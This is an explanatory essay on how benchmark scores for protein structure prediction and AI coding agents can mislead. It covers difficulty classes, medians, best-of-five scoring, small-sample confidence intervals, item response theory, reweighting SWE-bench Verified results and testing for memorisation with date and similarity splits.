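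*Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)* (Robin, Haas and colleagues, 2021) describes how the single-chain category classified targets by difficulty, using the average lDDT of the first models from all public servers. A target was easy if its average was 75 or more, medium if between 50 and 75, and hard if below 50.

CASP's difficulty classes depend partly on how well servers do, and CAMEO's depended entirely on it. Low averages on CAMEO's hard targets are therefore partly a result of how the class was defined, and weak servers could make a target "hard" even if the best server predicted it well. OpenComplex averaged 70.9 on the hard targets, which would have put them in the medium class if it had been the only server. The hard class also shrinks as servers improve. In CAMEO's archived table for one year of the now closed category, only 35 of 631 targets (5.5 percent) were hard, down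 from 8.4 percent. Better servers could explain the fall, but so could an easier set of proteins.

CAMEO's current category covers whole complexes, and its operators now classify targets by looking for templates before anyone makes a prediction. A protein sequence is easy if a known structure covers most of its length and has a sequence at least 85 percent identical to it. It is medium if the best match is weaker but still clear, and hard otherwise. A complex is hard if no single known structure provides at least a medium match for all its parts. *Beyond Single Chains* (Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3,266 of the 12,205 targets selected over 76 weeks, or 27 percent, were hard. The share is much larger than before because of both the new definition and the move to complexes, so "hard" means something different in the old and new tables. A statistical model can instead estimate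 difficulty and ability together.

Each server in the new category can choose which kinds of targets to accept, so the servers do not all receive the same ones. The paper therefore calls a simple comparison of their averages "meaningless". CAMEO's redesigned website shows only the number of predictions by default, and compares servers on the targets they have in common.

### Medians

A median can hide more than a mean. It is the middle score when the cases are ranked, so it doesn't depend on how bad the worst scores are. If fewer than half the cases are hard, a method can fail on all of them and the median will still come from the easy ones. Suppose a method scores between 88 and 96 on 60 easy targets, with a mean of 92, and zero on 40 hard ones. The mean over all 100 is 55.2, but the median is at least 88. AlphaFold2's median of 92.4 in the 2020 CASP round is compatible with a few mediocre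 predictions or many bad ones.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) give both statistics in *SimpleFold* for several methods, including a new one from their team at Apple. They tested the methods on 183 CAMEO targets and a harder set of 70 single chains from the 2020 CASP round. The scores below are TM-scores, which measure the similarity of two structures from 0 to 1. Two proteins that score above 0.5 usually have the same fold.

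| Method | CAMEO mean | CAMEO median | CASP mean | CASP median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.863 | 0.942 | 0.845 | 0.907 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.933 | 0.701 | 0.792 |
| SimpleFold (largest version) | 0.837 | 0.916 | 0.720 | 0.792 |

Every median is higher than the corresponding mean because a minority of poor predictions pulls the mean down. AlphaFold2 and ESMFold score almost the same on the CAMEO targets by either statistic, but on the CASP targets ESMFold's mean is 0.144 lower. ESMFold replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences, so someone who saw only the CAMEO results might conclude that alignments no longer mattered. ESMFold and SimpleFold have the same median on the CASP targets, so SimpleFold's slight advantage appears only in the means.

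The mean and median differ more for RMSD, which has no upper limit. ESMFold's median RMSD on the CASP targets was 4.0 ångströms and its mean was 8.7. A low percentile of accuracy, such as the level that 90 percent of predictions exceed, describes a typical failure better than either figure.

### Thresholds and best-of-five scores

Many benchmarks count a prediction as a success if its score passes a threshold. Suppose a method scores 92 on each of ten easy targets and 52 on each of ten hard ones, for a mean of 72. Its success rate is 100 percent with a threshold of 50 and 50 percent with a threshold of 60. The lower threshold hides the difference between easy and hard targets. The higher one shows that there is a difference, but the success rate would still be 50 percent if the method had scored 5 on each hard target instead of 52.

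Thresholds also exaggerate changes near the boundary. *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning* (2018) compares two ways of predicting structures for 41 hard CAMEO targets. One used predicted distances between residues, and the other used only predicted contacts. Using distances raised the average TM-score of the first models by about 9%, from 0.504 to 0.551, but raised the number of correct folds by about 30%, from 23 to 30. Both averages were close to 0.5, the usual boundary for a correct fold, so a modest improvement could move several targets across it.

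Another common practice is to let a method submit five answers and score only the best. If the five tries were independent and each had a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 0.4 this is 92 percent. The method that scored 86.4 percent on the benchmark where a fifth of the cases are hard would then score 98.4 percent, even though its accuracy on a single attempt is unchanged.

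Real gains can be much smaller, because five models from the same method tend to share their errors. In the 2018 comparison, taking the best of five raised the distance-based method's average TM-score only from 0.551 to 0.577. A user who does not know the true structure still cannot tell which model is best. A best-of-five score is fair only if the user can check the answers, as a programmer can by running tests on code. CAMEO scores up to five models per target but uses only the first in its averages, according to its *General Workflow*, so a server has to choose its own best model.

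### When there are few hard cases

Scores by class solve the problem of the case mix, but they often leave very few cases in the hard class. Suppose a method gets ten hard cases right out of ten. If its true failure rate on such cases is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

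p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10 the limit is 0.259, so a method that succeeds ten times out of ten could still fail on about one hard case in four.

A shortcut works for larger n. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For n above 30, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. With ten cases it gives 30 percent, which is a little too high.

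If a server had succeeded on all 59 of CAMEO's hard targets in the year to July 2024, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 hard targets, or five years' worth at that rate. One of CAMEO's monthly sets had 60 targets but only two hard ones, and success on both would leave an upper limit of 78 percent.

If there are some failures, the usual textbook interval for a success rate p̂ is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With only ten cases, the interval is unreliable. Nine successes give a range from 71 to 109 percent, and ten give 100 percent with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this interval for tests of large language models, which increasingly rely on small, specialised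 benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, also performed poorly. If all ten cases are successes, every resample also contains ten successes, so the bootstrap interval shows no uncertainty either. Other methods are much more reliable. For example, the Wilson score interval, which is suited to small samples, gives 60 to 98 percent for nine successes out of ten.

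All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If four of the ten hard targets are proteins from one family, a method that can predict one of them can probably predict the others, so the ten results contain less information than ten unrelated ones would. The true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

When an average covers only a few cases, one or two of them can also change a comparison. In CAMEO's table of 13 hard targets, OpenComplex led IntFOLD7 by 15 points. IntFOLD7 had returned no model for two of the targets. Its average on the other 11 was 65.6, which was 5 points below OpenComplex's average for all 13. The missing models are failures for someone who needs a prediction every time, but with only 13 targets, a temporary fault at one server could look like a difference in the ability to predict hard structures.

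### Benchmarks harder than ordinary use

A benchmark can also make a method look worse than it is for most users. The method described earlier succeeds on 98 percent of easy cases and 40 percent of hard ones. If 80 percent of a benchmark's cases are hard, the method scores 51.6 percent. A user whose own cases are 95 percent easy would get correct answers 95.1 percent of the time.

Developers have good reason to build such benchmarks, because cases that every method gets right can't show which method is better. *One protein is all you need* (2024) tests a way of adapting a predictor to each protein separately. Existing methods already predict most CAMEO entries accurately, so the paper keeps only the 18 of 194 test targets with room for improvement. That is a sensible way to test whether the adaptation helps, but an average over those 18 targets would be a poor guide to how often structure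 prediction works.

CAMEO's single-chain category also excluded the easiest cases by leaving out targets whose sequence closely matched that of a known structure. In their 2021 paper, Robin and colleagues counted how many of the PDB's 2020 releases this kind of filter would remove. After they grouped near-identical entries, 6,465 protein structures remained, and 3,158 of those had no closely related structure in the archive. The rest, slightly more than half, would have been easy to model from a template.

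A biologist whose proteins resemble the PDB's new entries would therefore encounter easy cases more often than CAMEO's averages imply. But the PDB is not a random sample of the proteins people work on. Hard cases may almost never come up in a laboratory that studies variants of a well-known enzyme, but may come up every week in one that studies fast-evolving viral proteins.

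## Measuring difficulty and reweighting the score

Estimating how a method would score on a different mix of cases requires first deciding which cases are hard. Benchmark developers usually judge difficulty by how little a case resembles ones with known answers, how long a person takes to solve it, how many steps of reasoning it needs, or how often current methods fail on it. The same case can be hard by one of these measures and easy by another.

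### Four ways to label a case

Benchmark organizers can label a case's difficulty by how closely it resembles known cases. They can do this before anyone makes a prediction, as CAMEO currently does, so later improvements in the methods don't change the label. But unfamiliar cases are not always difficult. In CASP's 2020 round, for example, three unfamiliar cases were simple pairs of helices.

Benchmark developers often measure the difficulty of programming tasks by how long they take people. Anyone can understand the unit, and an employer can compare it with the work that needs doing. Timing people is expensive, so developers usually ask for estimates instead. Counting the steps in an answer is even easier than collecting estimates, because the question writer can do it. Both measures assume that what is hard for people is also hard for the method.

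Defining difficulty by how often current methods fail avoids that assumption, but then those methods do badly on hard cases by definition. The label can also create differences where none exist. Suppose a method has a 50 percent chance of success on each of 100 equally difficult tasks, and we label the 50 or so that it fails on its first run "hard". On that run it scored zero on the hard tasks and 100 percent on the easy ones, but on a second run it would score about 50 percent on both. It is safer to label the cases using methods other than the one being tested, then keep the labels fixed. CASP came close to this in 2020, when AlphaFold2's results did not count toward the server averages.

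Some researchers try to predict the failure rate from the task itself. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) used 45,769 programming tasks, each attempted about five times by one AI model, to train a statistical model that predicts success from 54 features, such as the size of the code base and how scattered the correct fix was. Given one task the AI had solved and one it had not, the statistical model ranks them correctly about 86 percent of the time. It can give new tasks a difficulty label without further runs. But the label reflects the strengths and weaknesses of one AI model, and nobody can measure how scattered a fix is until someone has written it.

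### When people's labels don't match

Step counts predicted difficulty poorly in a test on Indian financial regulation. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave 12 language models 406 questions about rules from India's securities regulator and central bank. Questions were labelled "easy" if they needed one step (160 questions), "medium" if they needed several clauses or a calculation (182), and "hard" if they spanned several regulations or needed complex arithmetic (64). If these labels had tracked difficulty, each model's accuracy would have fallen from easy to medium to hard, but only three of the 12 models showed that pattern.

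Pall takes this as evidence against the labels, but the scoring may also have contributed. The main score came from matching text, so a correct sum in an unexpected format could count as wrong. Text matching rejected 99 of one model's answers, but another AI model accepted 93 of them when used as a judge. Difficulty still varied consistently by question type, which the step counts did not capture. The models averaged 84 percent on interpreting rules and 67 percent on numerical reasoning, and the types of question that were hard for one model were largely hard for the others.

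Human labels have done better in mathematics. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems that people graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each problem's difficulty from the models' answers. The median estimate broadly rises with the human grade, with exceptions such as the lowest grade in geometry, and the estimates vary more at the higher grades. In programming, *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reports that AI agents take more steps on tasks that people rated as harder.

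*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis on marking short school answers, measures human difficulty by how often two human markers disagree. It finds no reliable link between this measure and how well language models mark the same items. Whether human difficulty labels work therefore depends on the subject. Developers can check the labels by testing whether accuracy falls from each difficulty class to the next harder one for most methods, ideally including some that they did not use to build the benchmark.

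### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. Psychologists developed it for exams. Its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability is 50 percent if ability equals difficulty, 73 percent if ability is one unit higher, 88 percent if it is two units higher, and 12 percent if it is two units lower.

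Suppose three models have known abilities of −1, 1 and 3. Each tries a new question ten times, and they get it right 1, 5 and 9 times. The table shows how many correct answers the formula predicts for three possible difficulties.

| Ability | Correct out of 10 | Predicted if b = 0 | Predicted if b = 1 | Predicted if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
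| 3 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Total | 15 | 19.5 | 15.0 | 10.5 |

The best estimate of the difficulty b is the value that makes the observed answers most probable. At that value, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, which means the predicted total equals the observed total. Here, that gives b = 1.

Usually the abilities are unknown too, so a program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which items. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point is a convention.

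The method is most useful when test takers attempt different items, as CAMEO's servers now do. If a model with an ability of 1 solves one item half the time, and a model with an ability of 3 solves another item half the time, the items have the same failure rate but difficulties of 1 and 3. If every model tries every item equally often, however, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many correct answers it received. The one-parameter model then ranks the items exactly as their failure rates do, changes only the spacing between them, and does not remove the circularity.

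Difficulty is also hard to estimate for items that every model solves or that none does. If no model answers an item correctly, a higher difficulty b always fits better, so there is no finite best estimate. In Pall's test, all 12 models got the same 143 questions right and the same five wrong. Bayesian fitting gives such items a finite difficulty by assuming in advance which difficulties are plausible, but the answers show only that the five unsolved questions are harder than the rest, not how much harder.

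### A benchmark as a distribution of difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use IRT to examine a benchmark's whole range of difficulty instead of a few classes. They place each item at a difficulty z between 0 and 1, and write s(z) for a model's expected score on items of that difficulty. The benchmark score is then

S_B = (1/n) Σ s(zᵢ) = ∫ s(z) dν_B(z)

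Here ν_B is the benchmark's distribution of difficulty, which gives each of the n items a weight of 1/n. The formula is the earlier weighted average of class scores, with a continuous difficulty scale replacing the classes. If μ is the distribution of difficulty in the intended population, the score a user wants is ∫ s(z) dμ(z).

Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch between ν_B and μ by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of weight moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose 80 percent of a benchmark's items have a difficulty of 0.2 and 20 percent have a difficulty of 0.8, while the intended population is split evenly between those two difficulties. Matching them requires moving 30 percent of the total weight a distance of 0.6, so the mismatch is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

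This distance limits how far a benchmark can distort a comparison between two models. Let D_B be one model's lead over the other on the benchmark, D_μ its lead on the intended population, and W the Wasserstein distance. If the lead changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then

|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L × W

Suppose one method succeeds on 98 percent of easy cases and 40 percent of hard ones, while a rival succeeds on 99 and 60 percent. The rival's lead grows from 1 point to 20 points over a distance of 0.6. If it grows steadily, L is 0.19 / 0.6, or about 0.317, and the limit on the distortion is 0.317 × 0.18 = 0.057, or 5.7 points. The rival leads by 4.8 points on the benchmark and by 10.5 on the intended population, so the actual distortion equals the limit.

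The inequality also means that a model whose benchmark lead is larger than L × W must be ahead on the intended population. But estimating L requires results at each level of difficulty, and someone who has those can usually calculate the reweighted score directly, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the distortion than for correcting it.

A benchmark can also miss an improvement if its items leave gaps in the range of difficulty. Suppose a model improves only on items within some stretch of the difficulty scale, and a developer tests for the improvement with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the stretch is no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, it may contain no items. In that case, the test detects the improvement only 5 percent of the time, however often the developer repeats the test. A wider stretch must contain an item, so with enough repetitions the test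 will almost certainly detect the improvement.

The hidden improvements and reversed rankings that Sun and colleagues warn about may be rare. In the one-parameter model used to measure difficulty, greater ability improves the chance of success at every difficulty. An improvement therefore can't be confined to one range of difficulty, and two prediction models can't swap ranks when the mix of cases changes. The warnings apply only to the extent that real prediction models depart from the one-parameter model.

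Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For most of these, 12 language models of very different sizes tried each item up to 32 times. When nobody has specified an intended population, Sun and colleagues compare the benchmark with an even spread of difficulty. They prove that if nobody knows where on the scale two models differ, even weighting is the only weighting guaranteed to preserve their average difference. Ten benchmarks had a mismatch of 0.10 or more. The mismatch for MATH-500 was 0.164, so its items would have to move an average of 16.4 percent of the scale to be evenly spread. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10, including AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems (0.179), and HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items (0.165).

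These figures measure only how far a benchmark's distribution of difficulty is from an even spread, so a benchmark with too many easy items can get the same figure as one with too many hard items. The paper's plots of the distributions show which kind a benchmark has too many of.

A more serious limit is that Sun and colleagues scale difficulty separately within each benchmark. A problem harder than every item in the benchmark lies off the scale, so its absence affects neither the mismatch nor the gaps. A test of primary-school arithmetic could have a mismatch of zero. SWE-bench-Mini, a set of 50 programming tasks from a larger benchmark, has one of the lowest mismatches, at 0.053, although engineers expected most tasks in the larger benchmark to take less than an hour.

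### The same problem across subjects

An average can also hide weakness in one subject. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. They divide the items into k groups that the model treats as similar. Group i has a share wᵢ of the items and an accuracy aᵢ, and m is the overall accuracy. Each group gets a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the average:

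Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − m)/c)²)

The constant c depends on how widely the accuracies vary. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1, and Harmony is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

H = −(1/ln k) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Harmony is 1 if the weights are equal and close to 0 if one group has nearly all the weight. If a model is equally accurate on three groups, harmony is 1 when the groups are the same size but 0.58 when they make up 80, 10 and 10 percent of the items. A low value can therefore come from the benchmark's composition as well as from the model.

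Harmony can miss a large difference in accuracy between groups. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the example of a model that gets 90 percent in microbiology and 50 percent in plant biology, so its average describes neither. But if those are the only two groups and they are equally large, both are 20 points from the average, so their weights are equal and Harmony is a perfect 1. Reporting accuracy for each group would show the difference.

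Among 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, they single out ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Questions about biological concepts dominate it, so a model that is good at biology can get a high score despite being weak in physics, chemistry or geography. When they removed near-duplicate items, accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony. Some of that difference was to be expected, because they removed a larger share of items, up to half, from the low-Harmony benchmarks.

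### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI agent can fix problems in real software. It has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. The agent gets the code and a user's description of a problem, and edits the code. Tests hidden from the agent then check whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Three of them reviewed each task, judged whether the description and tests were fair, and estimated how long an engineer would need. OpenAI rejected 68.3 percent of the tasks. From the rest, it kept as many of the longest tasks as possible and chose others at random to reach 500. Of these, 196 were estimated to take under 15 minutes, 259 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 over an hour.

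Screening for fairness made the mix of tasks easier. In the original benchmark, about 22 percent of tasks (roughly 377 of 1,699) were estimated to take over an hour. If OpenAI kept every task that passed the screening, about one in eight of these longer tasks passed, compared with more than one in three of the shorter ones.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33.2 percent on the new one. A larger share of easy tasks could have caused the increase, so OpenAI compared scores within each time band. Those rose too, which a larger share of easy tasks alone can't explain, so removing unfair tasks must have helped. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original, scores within each band stayed about the same, so its higher overall scores came mainly from its larger share of easy tasks.

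The time estimates are rough. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a small trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks. Three of the four took longer than estimated, perhaps because the engineers did not know the code. But the estimates seem to put the tasks in a sensible order, since the correct fix changes an average of 5 lines of code in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. Brand and Denain also note that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, so the benchmark is uneven in subject as well as difficulty.

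Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results by time band for 88 combinations of model and software. This table merges the four bands into two. Vals AI's task counts for the shorter bands differ from OpenAI's by two.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under an hour (455) | Over an hour (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.6% | 83% | 49% |
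| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 82% | 42% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash have the same overall score, but Sonnet solved 34 of the 45 long tasks and Gemini only 22. Gemini did slightly better on the shorter ones. The one-parameter IRT model can't represent this pattern, because it predicts that the system with higher ability will do better at every difficulty. This pair is an extreme example chosen from a long table, so part of the gap may be luck.

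Long tasks are also more likely to have unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models check whether each task's tests required details that its description did not specify. In one task, the user asked only that a date field stop crashing, but the test required the exact output "0-0-0". Both models flagged 23 percent of all tasks, and the share rose with length, from 13 percent of tasks under 15 minutes to 25 percent of those between 15 minutes and an hour and 58 percent of those over an hour. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests for the flagged tasks, 61 percent of 2,186 fixes that had failed now passed. Scores on long tasks are therefore low partly because some of the tests are unfair.

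OpenAI had found similar faults by hand. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. It may have guessed the missing details from each project's conventions or learned them in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's descriptions or fixes from memory.

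In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July after an audit, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because scores are close to the maximum, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks it "Flawed".

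### Reweighting a score

Someone reweighting a score should start with difficulty labels that do not depend on the method being tested, check the grading of the cases labelled hard, and then calculate the method's success rate s_k in each class k. To estimate each class's share v_k of the intended population, a company could have its engineers sort a random sample of last year's programming jobs into the same time bands. The reweighted score is the average of the success rates s_k, weighted by the shares v_k instead of the benchmark's own shares.

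If half the company's jobs take over an hour, Claude Sonnet 5 would score 77.8 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash 65.8 percent, a 12-point gap between two models that tie on the benchmark. This assumes that the company's long jobs otherwise resemble the benchmark's long tasks, which is doubtful if the company's code is private or not in Python.

Giving more weight to a small class also makes the score less certain. If n_k is the number of benchmark cases in class k, the standard error is

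SE = √(Σ v_k² s_k(1 − s_k) / n_k)

The margin of error (1.96 standard errors) is about 3.5 points either way for Sonnet's original score and 6.5 points for the reweighted score. The reweighted margin is wider almost entirely because only 45 tasks now carry half the weight.

Reweighting a score cannot make up for cases missing from the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has only three tasks that would take an engineer more than four hours. Claude Opus 5 solved all three, but a model that fails on 63 percent of such tasks would still have a 5 percent chance of doing the same. The benchmark has no tasks that would take an engineer a month, so there are no results to reweight for projects of that length.

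Any report should therefore list the hardest class on its own line, with the number of cases and any known problems with the grading. For Claude Opus 5, that line would show 41 successes on 45 tasks of over an hour, with a note that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged the tests for more than half of the tasks in that class.

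## Checking how new the test cases are

Even a score on the hardest class can mislead if the method's training data included those cases or very similar ones. The most obvious form of this problem is contamination, where the training data contains test cases or their answers. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified, where leading models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory. Deleting the exact test cases from the training data is not enough, because a near copy can help a method almost as much. To support a claim that a problem is solved, results must therefore come from novel cases, which are held-out cases that are not closely similar to anything in the training data.

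### Random, date and similarity splits

The simplest way to hold cases out is a random split, in which developers shuffle all the known cases and set some aside, often a tenth, for testing. This works badly when cases come in families, as proteins do. Suppose each case has a probability t of going into the test set, and one of the test cases belongs to a family of m members. The chance that at least one of its relatives is in the training data is

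1 − t^(m−1)

If a random split assigns each case to the test set with a probability of 10 percent, a test case from a family of two has a 90 percent chance of having a relative in the training set. For a family of three, the chance is 99 percent. A random split therefore measures how well a method predicts cases related to those it was trained on. That is a fair test if future cases will come from the same families in the same proportions, but it reveals little about how the method will perform on new families.

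In a split by date, developers train only on what was public before a cutoff and test on what appeared later. CASP and CAMEO work this way in effect. A date split resembles real use, and it keeps the exact answers out of training as long as the developers respect the cutoff. However, the training data can still include older relatives of the new cases.

A split by similarity removes those relatives too. For example, *Top-down machine learning of coarse-grained protein force-fields* (2023) tests a neural network for simulating how proteins fold on 12 small, fast-folding proteins. Its training set contained no sequence more than 20 percent similar to any of the 12. The developers split the remaining data randomly, 90/10, to check the training, so one project can reasonably use both kinds of split.

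| Split | What it keeps out of training | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The test cases themselves | Close relatives of most test cases |
| By date | Everything published after the cutoff | Older relatives of the new cases |
| By similarity | The test cases and any relatives above a threshold | Relatives that the similarity measure misses |

A similarity split can miss some relatives of the test proteins, depending on how it measures similarity. Two proteins can share a fold with less than 20 percent of their residues in common, so a limit on sequence similarity does not guarantee that the test structures are new. If a predictor includes a language model that someone else trained on every public protein sequence, the test proteins and their relatives may also be in that model's training data, even though the developers excluded them from their own.

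### The ImageNet retest

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues ran a well-known check of this sort on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs sort into 1,000 categories. Developers had been tuning their programs against the same test photographs for years. The researchers collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that the programs' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them.

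Overfitting to the old test does not seem to explain this fall. If years of tuning had improved scores only on the old photographs, the newer programs should have lost most of their lead on the new ones, but the ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new photographs were probably slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the fall to a statistical bias in how the retest had matched the difficulty of old and new photographs. They estimated that this bias left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained. A lower score on new cases is therefore not enough to show memorisation, because the new cases may also be harder.

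### New structures of old proteins

Protein databases have the opposite problem, because many of their new entries closely resemble old ones. Laboratories often measure a protein again with a mutation, in a different crystal form, or from another species. A drug company may measure one enzyme with dozens of compounds that differ by a few atoms. All these structures count as new by date. They help explain why, by Robin and colleagues' count, more than half of the structures the PDB released in 2020 already had a close relative in the archive.

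AlphaFold2 may have made this worse. In a conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Mohnen and a co-author examined the structures that laboratories deposited after its release. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not rise, and the new entries clustered near proteins with known structures. Structures showing new shapes of a protein or its contacts with other molecules became more common, while those from new families or with new folds became less common. If this pattern holds, a test set of everything published after a cutoff will tend to contain fewer novel folds each year, and a method could score higher on a later set without having improved.

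CAMEO ran a simple baseline called "Naive AlphaFoldDB 100", which appears from its name to search AlphaFold DB, a public collection of AlphaFold2's predictions, for an entry with the target's exact sequence. Over six months it found one for 147 of 283 targets, and those entries had an average lDDT of 85.0. With missing predictions counted as zero, the average over all targets was 44.2. Every target was a newly released structure, but about half already had a good model in the database. Because the entries are predictions rather than measured structures, their accuracy is also evidence of AlphaFold2's quality. But a new server that scored 85 on those 147 targets would have given biologists models no more accurate, on average, than the ones they could already download.

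### Runs N' Poses

The clearest test of how success varies with novelty comes from co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold2. These models predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. Drug researchers mainly want to know a ligand's pose, the position and shape a small molecule takes when it binds to the protein.

*Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to test this. The researchers collected 2,600 high-resolution complexes that the PDB released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, and ran four co-folding models on them. They counted a pose as correct if it was within 2 ångströms RMSD of the measured pose and reproduced most of the distances between ligand and protein.

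An ordinary date split would have stopped there. Škrinjar and colleagues also scored each complex by its similarity to the training data, using a measure called SuCOS that compares two ligands in place. A program lays the binding pocket of a training complex over the pocket of the test complex. It then calculates F, the degree to which the two ligands have matching chemical features (charged groups, aromatic rings and so on) in the same positions, and P, the fraction of one ligand's volume that sticks out of the other. As *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) explains, P is 0 for a ligand buried entirely inside the training ligand and 1 for one that misses it completely. The SuCOS score is the average of F and 1 − P. Multiplying it by C, the fraction of the pocket that the two complexes share, discounts training ligands that bind somewhere else on the protein. The test complex gets the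 score of its nearest training complex k:

similarity = max over k of C_k × (F_k + 1 − P_k) / 2

If a training ligand has F = 0.8, P = 0.2 and C = 0.9, the similarity is 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.72. If the same ligand were in a pocket with only a tenth in common (C = 0.1), the similarity would be 0.08.

All four models correctly predicted most of the complexes that closely resembled the training data, but their success rates fell steeply as similarity decreased. Škrinjar and colleagues concluded that the models largely memorise poses. Success rates fell most for ligands that appeared in only one pocket in the training data. The models did somewhat better with common molecules such as cofactors, which appear in many different proteins.

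Unfamiliar complexes may also be harder for reasons unrelated to training, as the new ImageNet photographs were. They might have floppier ligands or shallower pockets. A researcher can check this by running a docking program that relies on physics instead of learned examples on the same complexes. If its success rate falls from 50 percent on the most familiar complexes to 40 percent on the least familiar, while a co-folding model's falls from 85 to 30, then these features can't explain most of the co-folding model's drop.

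Poor performance on unfamiliar complexes does not show that a model copies from its training data. Škrinjar and colleagues scored each complex once, using the measured ligand. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* applies a similar score to every pose that a model produces, which separates wrong poses that match a training ligand from wrong poses that match none. Only the first kind is good evidence of memorisation, since the second could mean that the model had learned nothing useful for that complex.

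How much similarity matters also depends on what is being compared. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026), which reuses the benchmark's predictions, records three measures for each case: the similarity of the protein sequences, the similarity of the ligands' chemical formulas, and the Runs N' Poses score. These can differ, since a familiar ligand may bind an unfamiliar protein. The published predictions also cover different cases for different models, so a fair comparison has to use the cases the models have in common, as *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) does with the four models it compares.

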